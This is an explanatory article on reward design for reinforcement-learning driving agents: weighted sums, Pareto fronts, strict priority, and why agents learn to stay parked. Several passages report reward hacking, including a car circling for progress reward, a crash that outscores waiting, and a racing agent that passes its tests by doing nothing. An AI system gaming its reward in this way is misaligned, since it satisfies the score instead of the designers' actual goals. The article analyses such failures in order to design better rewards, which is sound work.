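# Balancing competing objectives in reinforcement learning: reward design in automated driving and beyond

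## How a driving agent is given its goals

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Engineers use the method for games, robots, traffic signals and language models, and researchers have applied it to automated driving, mostly in simulators.

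A passenger wants a car to reach the destination, keep them safe, obey the law and not make them feel sick. Reward design turns such a list of goals into one number. Small mistakes in the reward can produce cars that crash, drive in circles or never leave the kerb. Textbooks mostly take the reward as given. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found that the field's standard textbook has only four paragraphs on how to design a reward when no performance measure already exists.

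### One short drive

Suppose a simulated car has to travel 200 metres from a parking bay to a pharmacy. Ten times a second, the agent reads the *state* (the car's position and speed, the lane markings and the nearby vehicles) and picks an *action* (a setting of steering, throttle and brake). The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. After each action, the simulator advances the world by a tenth of a second and issues the *reward*, a single number. The designer has set the reward to add 0.1 for every metre gained along the route and 10 on arrival, and to subtract 50 for a collision.

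The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which here means one trip. A completed trip without a crash earns 20 for the metres driven and 10 for arriving, so its return is 30. A trip that ends in a crash at the halfway point earns 10 and loses 50, so its return is −40. If the car never leaves the bay, the return is 0. The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest average return, so anything the reward omits has no influence on the search. For example, a completed trip without a crash has a return of 30 even if the car frightens cyclists along the way.

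Most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying each reward by a *discount factor*, γ, once for every step of delay. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) trains a driving agent with steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99. A reward ten seconds away then counts for 37 per cent of its full value, and a reward one minute away for about a quarter of one per cent. If the trip to the pharmacy takes 20 seconds, the 10 points for arriving are worth only about 1.3 at departure.

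In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) explains that an agent with a discount factor γ of 0 ignores everything beyond the next step, while an agent with γ = 1 has no reason to reach a goal sooner unless the reward itself favours doing so. He leaves the choice of γ to the designer, as part of describing the desired behaviour. For trips with a definite end, Knox and colleagues instead judge a driving reward by its undiscounted sum and regard discounting as an aid to learning, though nearly all the driving papers they examined do discount.

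The designer must also decide when an episode ends, which is usually when the car arrives, collides, leaves the road or runs out of time. This choice affects behaviour because the agent receives no further reward or penalty after the end. Suppose a car takes ten steps a second and receives a penalty of 0.1 for each one, to discourage dawdling. If a broken-down lorry blocks the road, waiting for a minute brings a total penalty of 60. If driving into the lorry brings a penalty of 50 and ends the episode, the car scores better by crashing than by waiting that long. Farama's *Rewards*, a documentation page for the driving simulator highway-env, gives this kind of incentive as the reason why the simulator generally forbids negative rewards.

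### Four groups of objectives, and where they collide

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, which penalizes scraping a bumper as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers scale the penalty with the square of the car's speed. Others penalize danger before any impact, often using time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would meet if neither changed course or speed.

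Progress terms reward distance covered, speed or arrival, or penalise delay. Comfort terms penalise strong acceleration, sharp steering and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a lurch. Rule terms cover matters such as keeping to the lane, the speed limit and right of way. Knox and colleagues also list objectives that the four groups omit, namely fuel, wear on the vehicle, pollution and the effects on people outside the car, whose interests may differ from the passenger's.

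Ordinary traffic sets these objectives against each other:

- Progress against safety: a tractor crawls along a two-lane road. Overtaking saves time and adds a risk that staying behind does not. Some published rewards pay a bonus for the overtaking itself.
- Safety against comfort: a child runs out between parked cars. Only full braking will do, and a comfort term that penalises hard braking charges the car for it.
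- Progress against traffic rules: a delivery van blocks the lane beside a solid centre line. The car can wait indefinitely or cross the line.
- Safety against traffic rules: a cyclist wobbles into the car's path, and the only free space lies across that same line.
- Progress against comfort: at a busy roundabout, the one usable gap demands brisk acceleration.

Human drivers settle such cases without much thought, often by bending the less important rule. Abouelazm and colleagues report that published rewards generally have no way to relax a rule when circumstances call for it. They also point out that safety and progress overlap however carefully the objectives are worded, because a car must move to reach its destination and its risk rises as soon as it does.

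### One number from unlike quantities

The usual way to combine the groups is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation:

reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × rules

Each word on the right is that group's score at the current time step, and each w is a fixed weight that the designer picks. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) builds its motorway agent this way, then divides the total by the sum of the weights. This division does not change how policies rank, because it scales all the weights equally. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the four weights set three independent trade-offs, such as how much jerk the designer will accept for one more metre of progress.

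In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) break a car trip down into things a designer can measure: duration in seconds, cost in dollars, acceleration in metres per second squared, jerk in metres per second cubed, and passenger satisfaction as a score. Adding these together has no meaning until somebody decides what each unit is worth in terms of the others, and physics doesn't determine those rates.

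The comfort mode in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows how the balance between objectives can depend on the choice of units. Its car-following reward adds twice a score for time to collision to one and a half times a score for the gap to the vehicle ahead, then subtracts the square of the jerk. If jerk were measured in feet instead of metres, the last term would be almost eleven times as large, and the same formula would favour much more timid driving.

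Published reward weights look arbitrary. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses two fixed rewards. The fuller one weights collisions at 3.0, comfort at 0.05, speed at 0.0025 and each time step at 0.000025. The simpler one weights collisions at 0.5 and the other three at zero. Abouelazm and colleagues say that designers have no intuitive guidelines for balancing the terms, and that the best weights may change with the manoeuvre.

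Money could serve as a common unit for comparing outcomes. Knox and colleagues suggest pricing each outcome by what people would pay for it, and note that governments already do this for deaths. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars. Other outcomes are harder to price. Breaking traffic law, for example, can lead to fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison. Shi and Knox would instead show a person pairs of invented trips and ask which trip they prefer, with each answer ruling out some of the possible exchange rates between outcomes. Both methods improve on the designer's guess by using people's stated preferences, but the exchange rates remain a value judgement.

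A planner can perform well without finely tuned weights. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a planner that considers 128 proposals for the car's own movement and scores them with weights such as 0.9 for progress and 0.15 for comfort. Varying the weights had only a minor effect on its performance. Removing whole terms noticeably reduced performance, and removing progress reduced it the most. A planner that picks from a list of proposals may have less room to exploit a badly set weight than a policy that learns from scratch, so the result may not apply to trained agents.

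Some designers multiply reward terms instead of simply adding them. *Beyond Policy Support* multiplies the progress score by factors such as lane alignment, speed and comfort, so that poor driving shrinks the reward for progress without making it negative. Weighted sums are still the usual method, despite mathematical limits on what they can express.

### Paying for outcomes and paying for hints

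Some terms in a reward measure outcomes the designer cares about, such as whether the car arrived or hit something. Others are added to guide learning, which is called *reward shaping*. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses both. When an episode ends, its agent receives a reward for completing the route or a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. At every earlier step, it earns reward for distance and speed and is penalised for straying from the centre of the lane. Passengers don't care about being in the centre of the lane for its own sake, but good drivers usually stay near it, so the lane term helps guide the agent towards good driving.

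Designers add intermediate rewards as hints because the reward for reaching the destination comes late and rarely. An untrained policy steers more or less at random and will almost never reach the pharmacy. If it were rewarded only for arriving, thousands of attempts would all return zero, and the algorithm would have no basis for preferring one to another. Researchers call such a reward *sparse*. A *dense* reward gives feedback at every step or nearly so. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which surveys work in the widely used CARLA simulator, classifies penalties for jerk and for closeness to obstacles as dense. Even when a trip succeeds, the algorithm has to work out which of several hundred actions contributed, and intermediate rewards make that easier.

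However, a hint can be wrong. A penalty for leaving the lane centre also penalises a car that moves over to give an erratic cyclist more room. Murphy gives an example from football: an agent that receives extra reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing the match.

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The classic example in driving is a car that drives in circles, collecting reward for progress on every lap, and never reaches its destination.

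*Potential-based shaping* prevents this trick. The designer gives every state a score, called its potential, and rewards the agent for the change in potential from one step to the next, with the discount factor applied to the later state. A car that drives in a circle loses on the second half of the lap what it gained on the first. This kind of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, which is not guaranteed with a flat reward for speed or lane position.

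### The design loop, and two reasons for a bad result

Few designers get a reward right without testing it, so they write one, train a policy with it, watch what the policy does, adjust the reward and repeat. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems that automate this loop, notes that researchers nickname it "graduate student descent". The paper also describes one round of the loop on a task in which a robot arm must press a button. A language model wrote eight rewards, and the system used each to train a policy for a million steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm that improves a policy through many small, limited changes. The best policy pressed the button in 89 per cent of attempts and the worst never did. The system kept the best reward and asked the language model to revise it.

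The score of zero may mean that this reward gave a higher return for something other than pressing the button, or that pressing the button would have earned the highest return but PPO did not discover this within a million steps.

The same ambiguity arises when a car learns to stay parked. The reward may be wrong, with penalties so high that even a perfect drive has a negative return and staying parked is the best policy. Alternatively, the reward may be right and the optimisation may have failed. A careful drive would earn far more than staying parked, but the early policy crashed on nearly every trip, so each small change towards driving lowered the return and the algorithm settled on not moving. Staying parked is then a *local optimum*, meaning that no small change to the policy would raise the return, though a very different policy would.

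The two faults need different repairs, and confusing them can do harm. Cutting the collision penalty will probably get the stationary car moving, but if the original penalty was correct, the new one allows more crashes than anyone wanted, even after the car has learned to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the true penalty as the target, but starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the policy improves.

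A simple comparison can often distinguish a faulty reward from a failure of the learning algorithm. The designer takes an example of the wanted behaviour, from a human driver or a hand-written script, and compares its return with that of the learned behaviour under the same reward. If the wanted behaviour scores lower, the reward is wrong. If it scores higher, the algorithm failed to find a higher-scoring policy, although the reward may still rank some third and worse policy above both.

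*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* applies similar reasoning to simulated humanoid robots that should walk or crawl. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than three quarters of the available reward, but two of the paper's authors rated all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning process was to blame, the researchers wrote two scripts by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward, so the fault lay in the reward design.

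Such a comparison requires the return, but many driving papers report only crashes and completed routes. Knox and colleagues found this in most of the eight papers with shaped rewards that they studied closely, so they could not tell how much the reward and the training each contributed to the frequent collisions.

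## What the mathematics says about adding goals together

Before a designer adds the objectives together, a policy has a separate return for each of them. A drive to the pharmacy might earn 8 for progress and 6 for safety. Researchers write these numbers as a list, the *vector-valued return*. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, defines it as an average over episodes, because traffic involves chance and a policy may too:

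V(π) = average of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here π is the policy, γ is the discount factor, and each r is the list of rewards at one time step, one per objective.

Two lists do not always have an order. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, give the usual rule. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that scores (8, 6) dominates one that scores (7, 6), but between (8, 6) and (5, 9) neither dominates. The *Pareto front* consists of the policies that no other policy dominates, so improving any objective means worsening another. (Some authors keep the name for the scores of those policies.)

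Someone still has to choose a policy from the front. Felten and colleagues distinguish two groups of people. Some know their preferences before the search begins and can turn the lists into single numbers then, while others would rather see the options first. A designer who writes a weighted sum sets preferences before the search, often without knowing the options.

### A compromise that no weight selects

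Suppose a car has only three policies for a trip. Stop never leaves the parking bay, Careful drives slowly and Fast drives at top speed. Suppose their scores for progress and safety are (0, 10), (4, 5) and (10, 0), respectively. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front.

Let w be the weight on progress and 1 − w the weight on safety. The weighted totals are 10(1 − w) for Stop, 4w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − w for Careful, and 10w for Fast.

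| Weight on progress | Stop | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

Careful beats Stop only if 5 − w is more than 10 − 10w, which requires w above 0.556. It beats Fast only if 5 − w is more than 10w, which requires w below 0.455. No value of w meets both conditions, so Careful is never the best policy. As the designer raises w, the best policy switches from Stop to Fast at 0.5.

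The reason is clear on a graph with progress on the horizontal axis, safety on the vertical axis and the three policies marked as points. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the ratio of the weights sets its slope. Maximising the total means sliding this line outwards until it touches only the last point or points. A rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose their *convex hull*, and the sliding line always leaves the hull at its boundary, whatever the line's slope. Careful lies inside the hull, one point of safety below the straight edge from Stop to Fast, which passes through (4, 6).

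*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes policies that lie in concave regions of the Pareto front, where no linear weighting favours them. As a result, according to Dornheim, linear weighting in practice misses balanced solutions, and a small change in the weights can cause a huge change in policy.

Changing the units does not help. If the designer measured safety on a scale of 0 to 100, the jump would happen at a different weight, but Careful would still lie inside the hull.

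Even a compromise on the hull can be hard to find. If Careful scored 6.1 for safety instead of 5, it would have the highest total only for weights between about 0.494 and 0.504. A designer who tried 0.49 and then 0.51 would see the car go from never moving to driving at full speed, and might conclude that no weight would produce a compromise.

### Letting the car toss a coin

So far each policy has followed a fixed rule, but a policy can also choose at random. Suppose the car tosses a fair coin before each trip and follows Stop on heads and Fast on tails. Its average scores are (5, 5), so it is as safe as Careful and makes more progress. This random policy therefore dominates Careful, which is no longer on the Pareto front.

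The designer can reach any point on the line from Stop to Fast by changing the odds. The same works for any pair of policies, so allowing random choice makes the set of achievable averages convex, meaning it has no dents. Dornheim notes that random policies can dominate fixed ones when there are several objectives. With a single reward, some fixed policy normally does at least as well as any random one.

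This is a serious defence of the weighted sum. It never selected Careful because something better was available.

However, the weighted sum does not favor the coin flip either. At w = 0.5, a car that follows Fast with probability p and Stop otherwise has an average total of 0.5 × 10p + 0.5 × 10(1 − p), which is 5 for every value of p. Never moving and always driving at full speed therefore score the same as any mixture of the two, and chance events in training will determine which mixture the car learns. At any other weight, either Stop or Fast alone has the highest total.

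The coin flip may also satisfy nobody on a particular trip. Half the passengers never leave the bay and the other half ride at the risk level of Fast. Suppose a passenger judges a trip by whichever of its two scores is lower, so that good progress cannot make up for poor safety. There are two ways to apply this judgement to the coin flip:

- Score the average outcome. The averages are (5, 5), so the coin flip scores 5 and beats Careful, which scores 4.
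- Average the scores of the outcomes. A Stop trip scores 0 and so does a Fast trip, so the coin flip scores 0 and loses to Careful.

Scoring the average outcome is called *scalarised expected return*, and averaging the scores is called *expected scalarised return*. Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, describes the difference as doing well over many runs versus doing well within each run. Scoring the average might be reasonable for a fleet operator who answers for yearly totals, but not for a passenger who takes one trip.

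A weighted sum always gives the same answer whether one averages the scores before or after applying fixed weights and adding. It therefore gives the coin flip the same total as a car that scores (5, 5) on every trip, although passengers would notice a large difference.

The example assumes that Careful scores (4, 5) every time. If the safety score counted actual crashes, Careful would be a gamble too, with better odds than Fast, and the contrast with the coin flip would be less sharp.

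### Safety first, then progress

Some people would reject any exchange rate between safety and progress. Under *strict priority*, also called lexicographic ordering, the safer policy always ranks higher and progress only breaks ties, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only when the first letters match. In the example, this ranks Stop first, Careful next and Fast last.

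A weighted sum gives the same ranking for any w below 0.455, which means weighting safety more than 1.2 times as heavily as progress. For a short list of policies, some finite weight on safety relative to progress always works. It must exceed the most progress that any policy on the list gains per point of safety lost.

When safety scores can be arbitrarily close together, no finite weight on safety makes a weighted sum rank every pair of policies as strict priority does. Suppose a car follows Careful on 998 trips in a thousand and Stop on the other two, averaging 3.992 for progress and 5.01 for safety. Strict priority ranks it above the coin flip, which scores 5 on both, because its safety score is 0.01 higher. A weighted sum agrees only if safety weighs over 100 times as much as progress. If the gap in safety were 0.001, the ratio would have to exceed 1,000.

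Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version for *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. No such reward reproduces the strict-priority ranking if at least two of the objectives matter and rank the policies in ways that are neither identical nor exactly opposite. Driving objectives will nearly always meet that condition.

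The theorem concerns the full ranking of policies. Identifying only the best policy is much easier, and Skalse and Abate point out that any single fixed policy is optimal under some Markov reward. In the example, Stop is the best policy under strict priority, and any w below 0.5 selects it, even when the car may mix policies at random. Skalse and Abate still require the full ranking because training in a complex environment seldom reaches the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

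If a problem has finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight on safety always makes the strict-priority choice optimal. With a continuous choice this can fail, but only slightly. Suppose a car at speed v scores v for progress and 10 − v² for safety. Strict priority for safety selects a speed of zero. If the weighted sum counts safety k times as much as progress, the best speed is 1/(2k), which is 0.05 when k is 10 and 0.005 when k is 100. This speed never reaches zero, but the difference is too small for passengers to notice.

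Few designers want strict priority, because it keeps the car in its bay whenever leaving would reduce safety at all. Dornheim describes a softer version, *thresholded lexicographic ordering*, in which safety counts only up to a set level. With the level at 5, Stop and Careful both count as 5 for safety and Fast counts as 0. Progress then breaks the tie in favor of Careful, which no fixed weights could have selected from the same three policies.

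### Whether one number can be enough

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, proposed in 2004, holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued more broadly that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Vamplew and colleagues quote them as saying that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that methods for several objectives are solutions to specialised cases.

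Vamplew and colleagues replied that a weighted combination misses the concave parts of the front and that no single number can represent strict priority. They also argued that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list with one entry and any method that handles lists can handle it. An agent that learns about each objective separately can also adapt quickly when its user's priorities change, whereas one that has seen only the total has no basis for doing so.

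They also argued that no single signal could combine an animal's pain, which needs an immediate response, with its hunger, which can wait for hours or days. This is less convincing, since a single reward could depend on how hungry the animal is and how long it has gone without food.

The geometric argument is a sound objection to weighted sums, but a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Suppose the designer gives no reward during the trip and, at the end, gives a reward equal to the lower of the two scores. Stop, Fast and a coin flip between them each get 0, while Careful gets 4, so maximizing this single reward selects the compromise. However, the reward depends on the whole trip, so either the reward function needs a memory or the state has to include running totals of progress and safety.

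Memory explains why this does not contradict another theorem by Skalse and Abate. They assume that the ranking of policies depends only on the average return for each objective. They also require the single reward to work with the original states, actions and discount factor. Under these conditions, if any Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does so too. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out several natural goals:

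- maximising whichever objective has the lowest average return;
- reaching a set level on as many objectives as possible;
- maximising progress while keeping average safety above a limit.

The end-of-trip payment avoids the theorem because it adds memory and scores each trip instead of the averages.

Skalse and Abate find similar limits for attitudes to risk. Someone may prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. In general, if a task already has a reward, no Markov reward on the same states can add this kind of caution to it. Markov rewards also usually can't express goals about what an agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to its starting point or, for a driver, keeping an escape route open.

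*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts with a designer, Alice, rather than a list of objectives. Alice knows what she wants and needs a reward that will convey it to an agent, Bob. She may describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trips. For each kind of task, the paper proves that some combinations of task and environment have no suitable Markov reward.

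One example has two states, with a choice between actions A and B in each. Alice accepts either policy that takes different actions in the two states. If both A-then-B and B-then-A are optimal, then A and B must be equally good in each state. A-then-A and B-then-B are therefore also optimal, which Alice did not want. The same problem arises for a robot that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

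The proof covers environments with finitely many states, deterministic policies and a discount factor set by the environment. It compares policies by their return from the starting state and does not address whether the agent would learn them. Memory removes the two-state problem, because if the state at the second choice includes the first action, it is easy to write a reward for doing the opposite.

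Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions, with 200 sets per setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They caution that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

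They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments while no single reward works in all of them. In driving, it may therefore be impossible to replace a reward that suits a motorway and another that suits a town centre with one that works in both, even if the two rewards express the same wishes.

### Conditions for a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find exactly what has to be true of a person's goals for the hypothesis to hold. They treat goals as preferences between histories, meaning complete records of what an agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories. Their theorem is that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if, and only if, these meet five conditions:

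- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when both are mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
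- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories does not reverse the preference between them, and multiplies its strength by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

The first four conditions come from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a number for every history, and the reward for a step can be the change in that number. That reward may depend on everything that has happened, but the fifth condition removes the need to remember that history. A passenger who does not mind one emergency stop but is furious at the third violates this condition, unless the state includes a count of the stops. The theorem also lets the discount factor vary from step to step, while most driving agents use a fixed one.

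Putting one goal strictly ahead of another violates continuity. Suppose a person prefers arriving safely to staying at home, and staying at home to crashing. Continuity requires that some chance of a crash, above zero, would make setting out exactly as good as staying at home. For most people, a tiny chance would do so. A person who puts safety strictly first would refuse to set out at any chance above zero, so no chance makes the two options equally good.

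A limit on average safety breaks independence. Suppose a fleet manager wants as much progress as possible, provided that average safety is at least 5. Careful meets the limit and Fast does not, so the manager prefers Careful. Now suppose half of all trips will be Stop, whichever option the manager chooses for the other half. Choosing Careful gives average progress of 2 and average safety of 7.5, while choosing Fast gives 5 for both. Both choices now meet the limit, so the manager prefers Fast because it makes more progress. Bowling and colleagues use the same kind of reversal to show that constrained goals do not always fit their account.

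The two sides disagree about whether rationality requires the theorem's conditions, and the theorem doesn't settle this. If rationality does require them, the manager's goal in such cases is confused and needs rewriting. If the manager is being sensible, the conditions are too narrow. A manager with a yearly limit on crashes will see nothing odd in the reversal, because when some cars stay parked, the others can crash more often without exceeding the limit.

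Bowling and colleagues consider a taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Even the first condition is demanding in this case, because it requires a judgment on every possible combination of the three. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis gives up goals that cannot be compared or lack a common measure.

Another approach keeps most of the conditions but drops continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) build on work by the mathematician Melvin Hausner, who showed that preferences without continuity correspond to lists of numbers in strict order of priority. They identify a simple condition under which preferences need a two-number reward, assuming that past events do not affect preferences about what comes next. They also prove that the best policies for such rewards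 keep many convenient properties of the single-reward case, unlike the best policies under constraints. Strict priority is therefore a smaller departure from standard theory than a limit on average risk, although engineers may find the limit more natural.

### Scores that are not weighted sums

A designer can also keep the returns separate and combine them with a curved formula (*non-linear scalarisation*). One family of formulas, named after Pafnuty Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff), scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights, Stop and Fast each fall 10 points short on one objective, while Careful's larger shortfall is 6, so Careful wins among the three fixed policies. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a smoothed version of this score to train agents on simulated city-planning problems whose Pareto fronts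 have dents and gaps.

Curved scores make learning harder. Many standard algorithms estimate the value of a situation by adding the next reward to the value of what follows, which no longer works when the score is curved. Algorithms that adjust the policy directly have a different problem, which Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) analyse in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. To improve a curved score, these algorithms must calculate how much an extra point of each objective is worth at the current average return, but they can only estimate that average from sample trips.

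Suppose an extra point of progress is worth 1 divided by the average progress, so that gains matter more when progress is poor. If the true average is 5, the correct value is 0.2. If half the sample estimates are 4 and half are 6, the algorithm will use 1/4 half the time and 1/6 the other half, an average of about 0.208. The value is therefore too high on average, even though the errors in the estimates of progress cancel out. Larger batches of trips shrink this bias but require many more trips.

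Ganesh and Aggarwal show that, because of the bias, the number of samples existing methods need grows roughly with the fourth power of the accuracy wanted, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. They prove that a method that randomly varies its batch size needs only about four times as many samples to halve the error, which matches the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. If the formula is smooth enough, a simpler method achieves the same rate.

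Their method uses a *concave* formula (one that curves downwards) to score the average outcome. With such a formula, the score of the average outcome is never lower than the average of the individual outcomes' scores. Any concave formula that rewards both objectives will rank the coin flip at least as high as Careful, so the method does not help the passenger who cares about a single trip.

Chance makes learning harder even in very small problems. Ding tested several algorithms on Space Traders, a simple problem with random events, where the score was a nonlinear function of the average outcome. The basic algorithm did better when the agent's state included statistics from past episodes, but it still did not find the right policy in every run. A method that commits to a whole plan in advance was more reliable, but it does not scale to complex problems.

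### How common the dents are

The theorems prove that a weighted sum can miss a good compromise, but not how often this happens on the road. The scores for Stop, Careful and Fast were invented to produce a dent, and Jiang and colleagues also designed their test problems to have dents.

Some driving choices probably have no dent. Suppose a car can travel at any speed v from 0 to 10, progress equals v, and safety is 10 − v²/10, so each extra unit of speed reduces safety more than the last. A speed of 5 then scores (5, 7.5), well outside the line from Stop to Fast. Weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on progress select speeds of 3.3, 5 and 7.5, so the designer can adjust the car's behaviour smoothly by changing the weights.

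Choices between distinct manoeuvres are more likely to produce dents in the front. For example, a car can overtake a tractor or stay behind it. Driving halfway into the oncoming lane saves little time and adds considerable danger, so intermediate behaviour may be worse than either extreme. A real trip mixes both kinds of choice, and the shape of the front depends on the traffic, the road and how the designer measures safety.

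Researchers can't determine the shape of the front from a set of trained policies alone, because training may miss policies that a weighted sum would favour. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) measured the direction in which each objective pushed the policy during training on simulated control tasks. The objectives pushed against each other in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps, and combining them early cancelled 60 to 65 per cent of the learning signal. The researchers still used a weighted sum but applied the weights later in each update, and they found broader fronts than earlier methods had. At least some of the gaps in earlier results therefore came from training rather than from the shape of the front.

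If a driving agent turns from timid to reckless as its reward weights change, the designer can repeat the earlier comparison with a careful hand-written script, this time plotting the separate scores. If the script's point falls inside the line joining the two trained policies, then for any choice of weights, at least one of them outscores the script. If it falls outside the line, the script outscores both for some choice of weights, and training with those weights should have found a policy at least as good as the script.

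## Why standing still can be the best-paid policy

A car that stays parked has a known return, while the return from driving is uncertain. Even when driving well brings a much higher return than parking, an agent that drives badly can do better by staying parked. *Conservative behaviour* means giving up more progress than the designer wanted in order to avoid penalties, and in the extreme case the car never moves.

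### The break-even crash rate

Suppose a finished trip has a return of R and staying parked has a return of 0. A crash halfway has a return of R/2 − C, because the car has earned half the progress reward and then pays a collision penalty of C. If the car crashes on a share p of its trips, the average return from driving is:

(1 − p) × R + p × (R/2 − C) = R − p × (R/2 + C)

Driving beats parking only if this is above zero, which means:

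p < R / (R/2 + C)

Knox and colleagues use this kind of comparison to work out how much risk is acceptable under a given reward function. The method relies on the continuity condition of expected utility theory, under which there is some crash rate at which setting out is exactly as good as staying at home.

With R = 1 and C = 10, the break-even crash rate is 1/10.5, or about 9.5 per cent, so a car that crashes on ten trips in a hundred would earn more by parking than by driving. At break-even, the car covers C/R trip lengths for every crash. With these values, driving earns more than parking only if the car averages more than ten trip lengths per crash.

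If the designer wants the car to drive only when it crashes on fewer than one trip in 100,000, R/2 + C must equal 100,000, so the crash penalty C must be about 100,000. Published driving rewards generally set far lower penalties. The reward for the 200-metre pharmacy trip is even more lenient. A finished trip returns 30 and a crash at the halfway point returns −40, so driving has a higher expected return than staying at home unless the crash rate exceeds 43 per cent.

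The same penalty can produce opposite behaviour when the probability of danger changes. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2021) describes an agent that can walk along the edge of a cliff or take a longer path further from it. At each step, a push towards the cliff occurs with a fixed probability. When that probability is 0.1, the longer path has the higher average return. When it is 0.01, the path along the edge has the higher return, although the penalty for falling is the same. A designer could adjust the penalty to suit the probability, but seldom knows the probability beforehand.

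Training simulated pedestrians involves a similar trade-off. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) varied the collision penalty and found that the pedestrians reached their destinations most reliably when it was about 0.05. Both larger and smaller penalties made their navigation worse.

### How a beginner gets stuck

An untrained policy might crash on 90 per cent of its trips. With R = 1, driving then earns more reward than parking only if C is below about 0.61. But if C is below 0.5, R/2 − C is positive, so even a certain crash earns more than staying parked. Only a penalty between 0.5 and 0.61 makes driving better than parking for this policy and a certain crash worse.

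A penalty of 100,000 reflects what the designer wants from a fully trained driver, but it gives a driver that has just started learning an average return of about −90,000 per trip. Even with a penalty of 10, the new driver averages −8.45 per trip.

Suppose the beginner leaves the bay with probability q and C is 10. Its average return is −8.45 × q, so even a small reduction in q raises it. Learning to drive better would also raise it, but that takes many attempts in different situations, whereas staying in the bay changes only one decision. An algorithm that improves the policy in small steps can therefore reduce q until the car hardly ever moves.

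The car then stops gathering the experience it needs to drive better. If it leaves the bay once in a thousand episodes, a thousand practice drives take a million episodes. Its estimate that driving loses 8.45 points per trip remains correct at its current skill level. A car that crashed on only one trip in a thousand would earn about 0.99 points per trip, but this one has no data from driving that well. Knox and colleagues call this a "conservative local optimum of not moving".

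An experiment with a simulated racing car shows how such a policy can look successful. In *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained agents with three learning algorithms on a track with obstacles. Their revised reward added 1.4 for reaching new road and subtracted 1 for each step, 200 for risky driving near the edge and 600 for hitting an obstacle. They then tested each agent for 1,000 episodes.

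The agent trained with a deep Q-network, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, chose "no action" at every step. It never left the track and came close to the edge only 42 times, compared with 3,177 times for the PPO agent. Wu and colleagues rated the deep Q-network agent best overall on the test scores, but after counting its actions they concluded that its policy was invalid.

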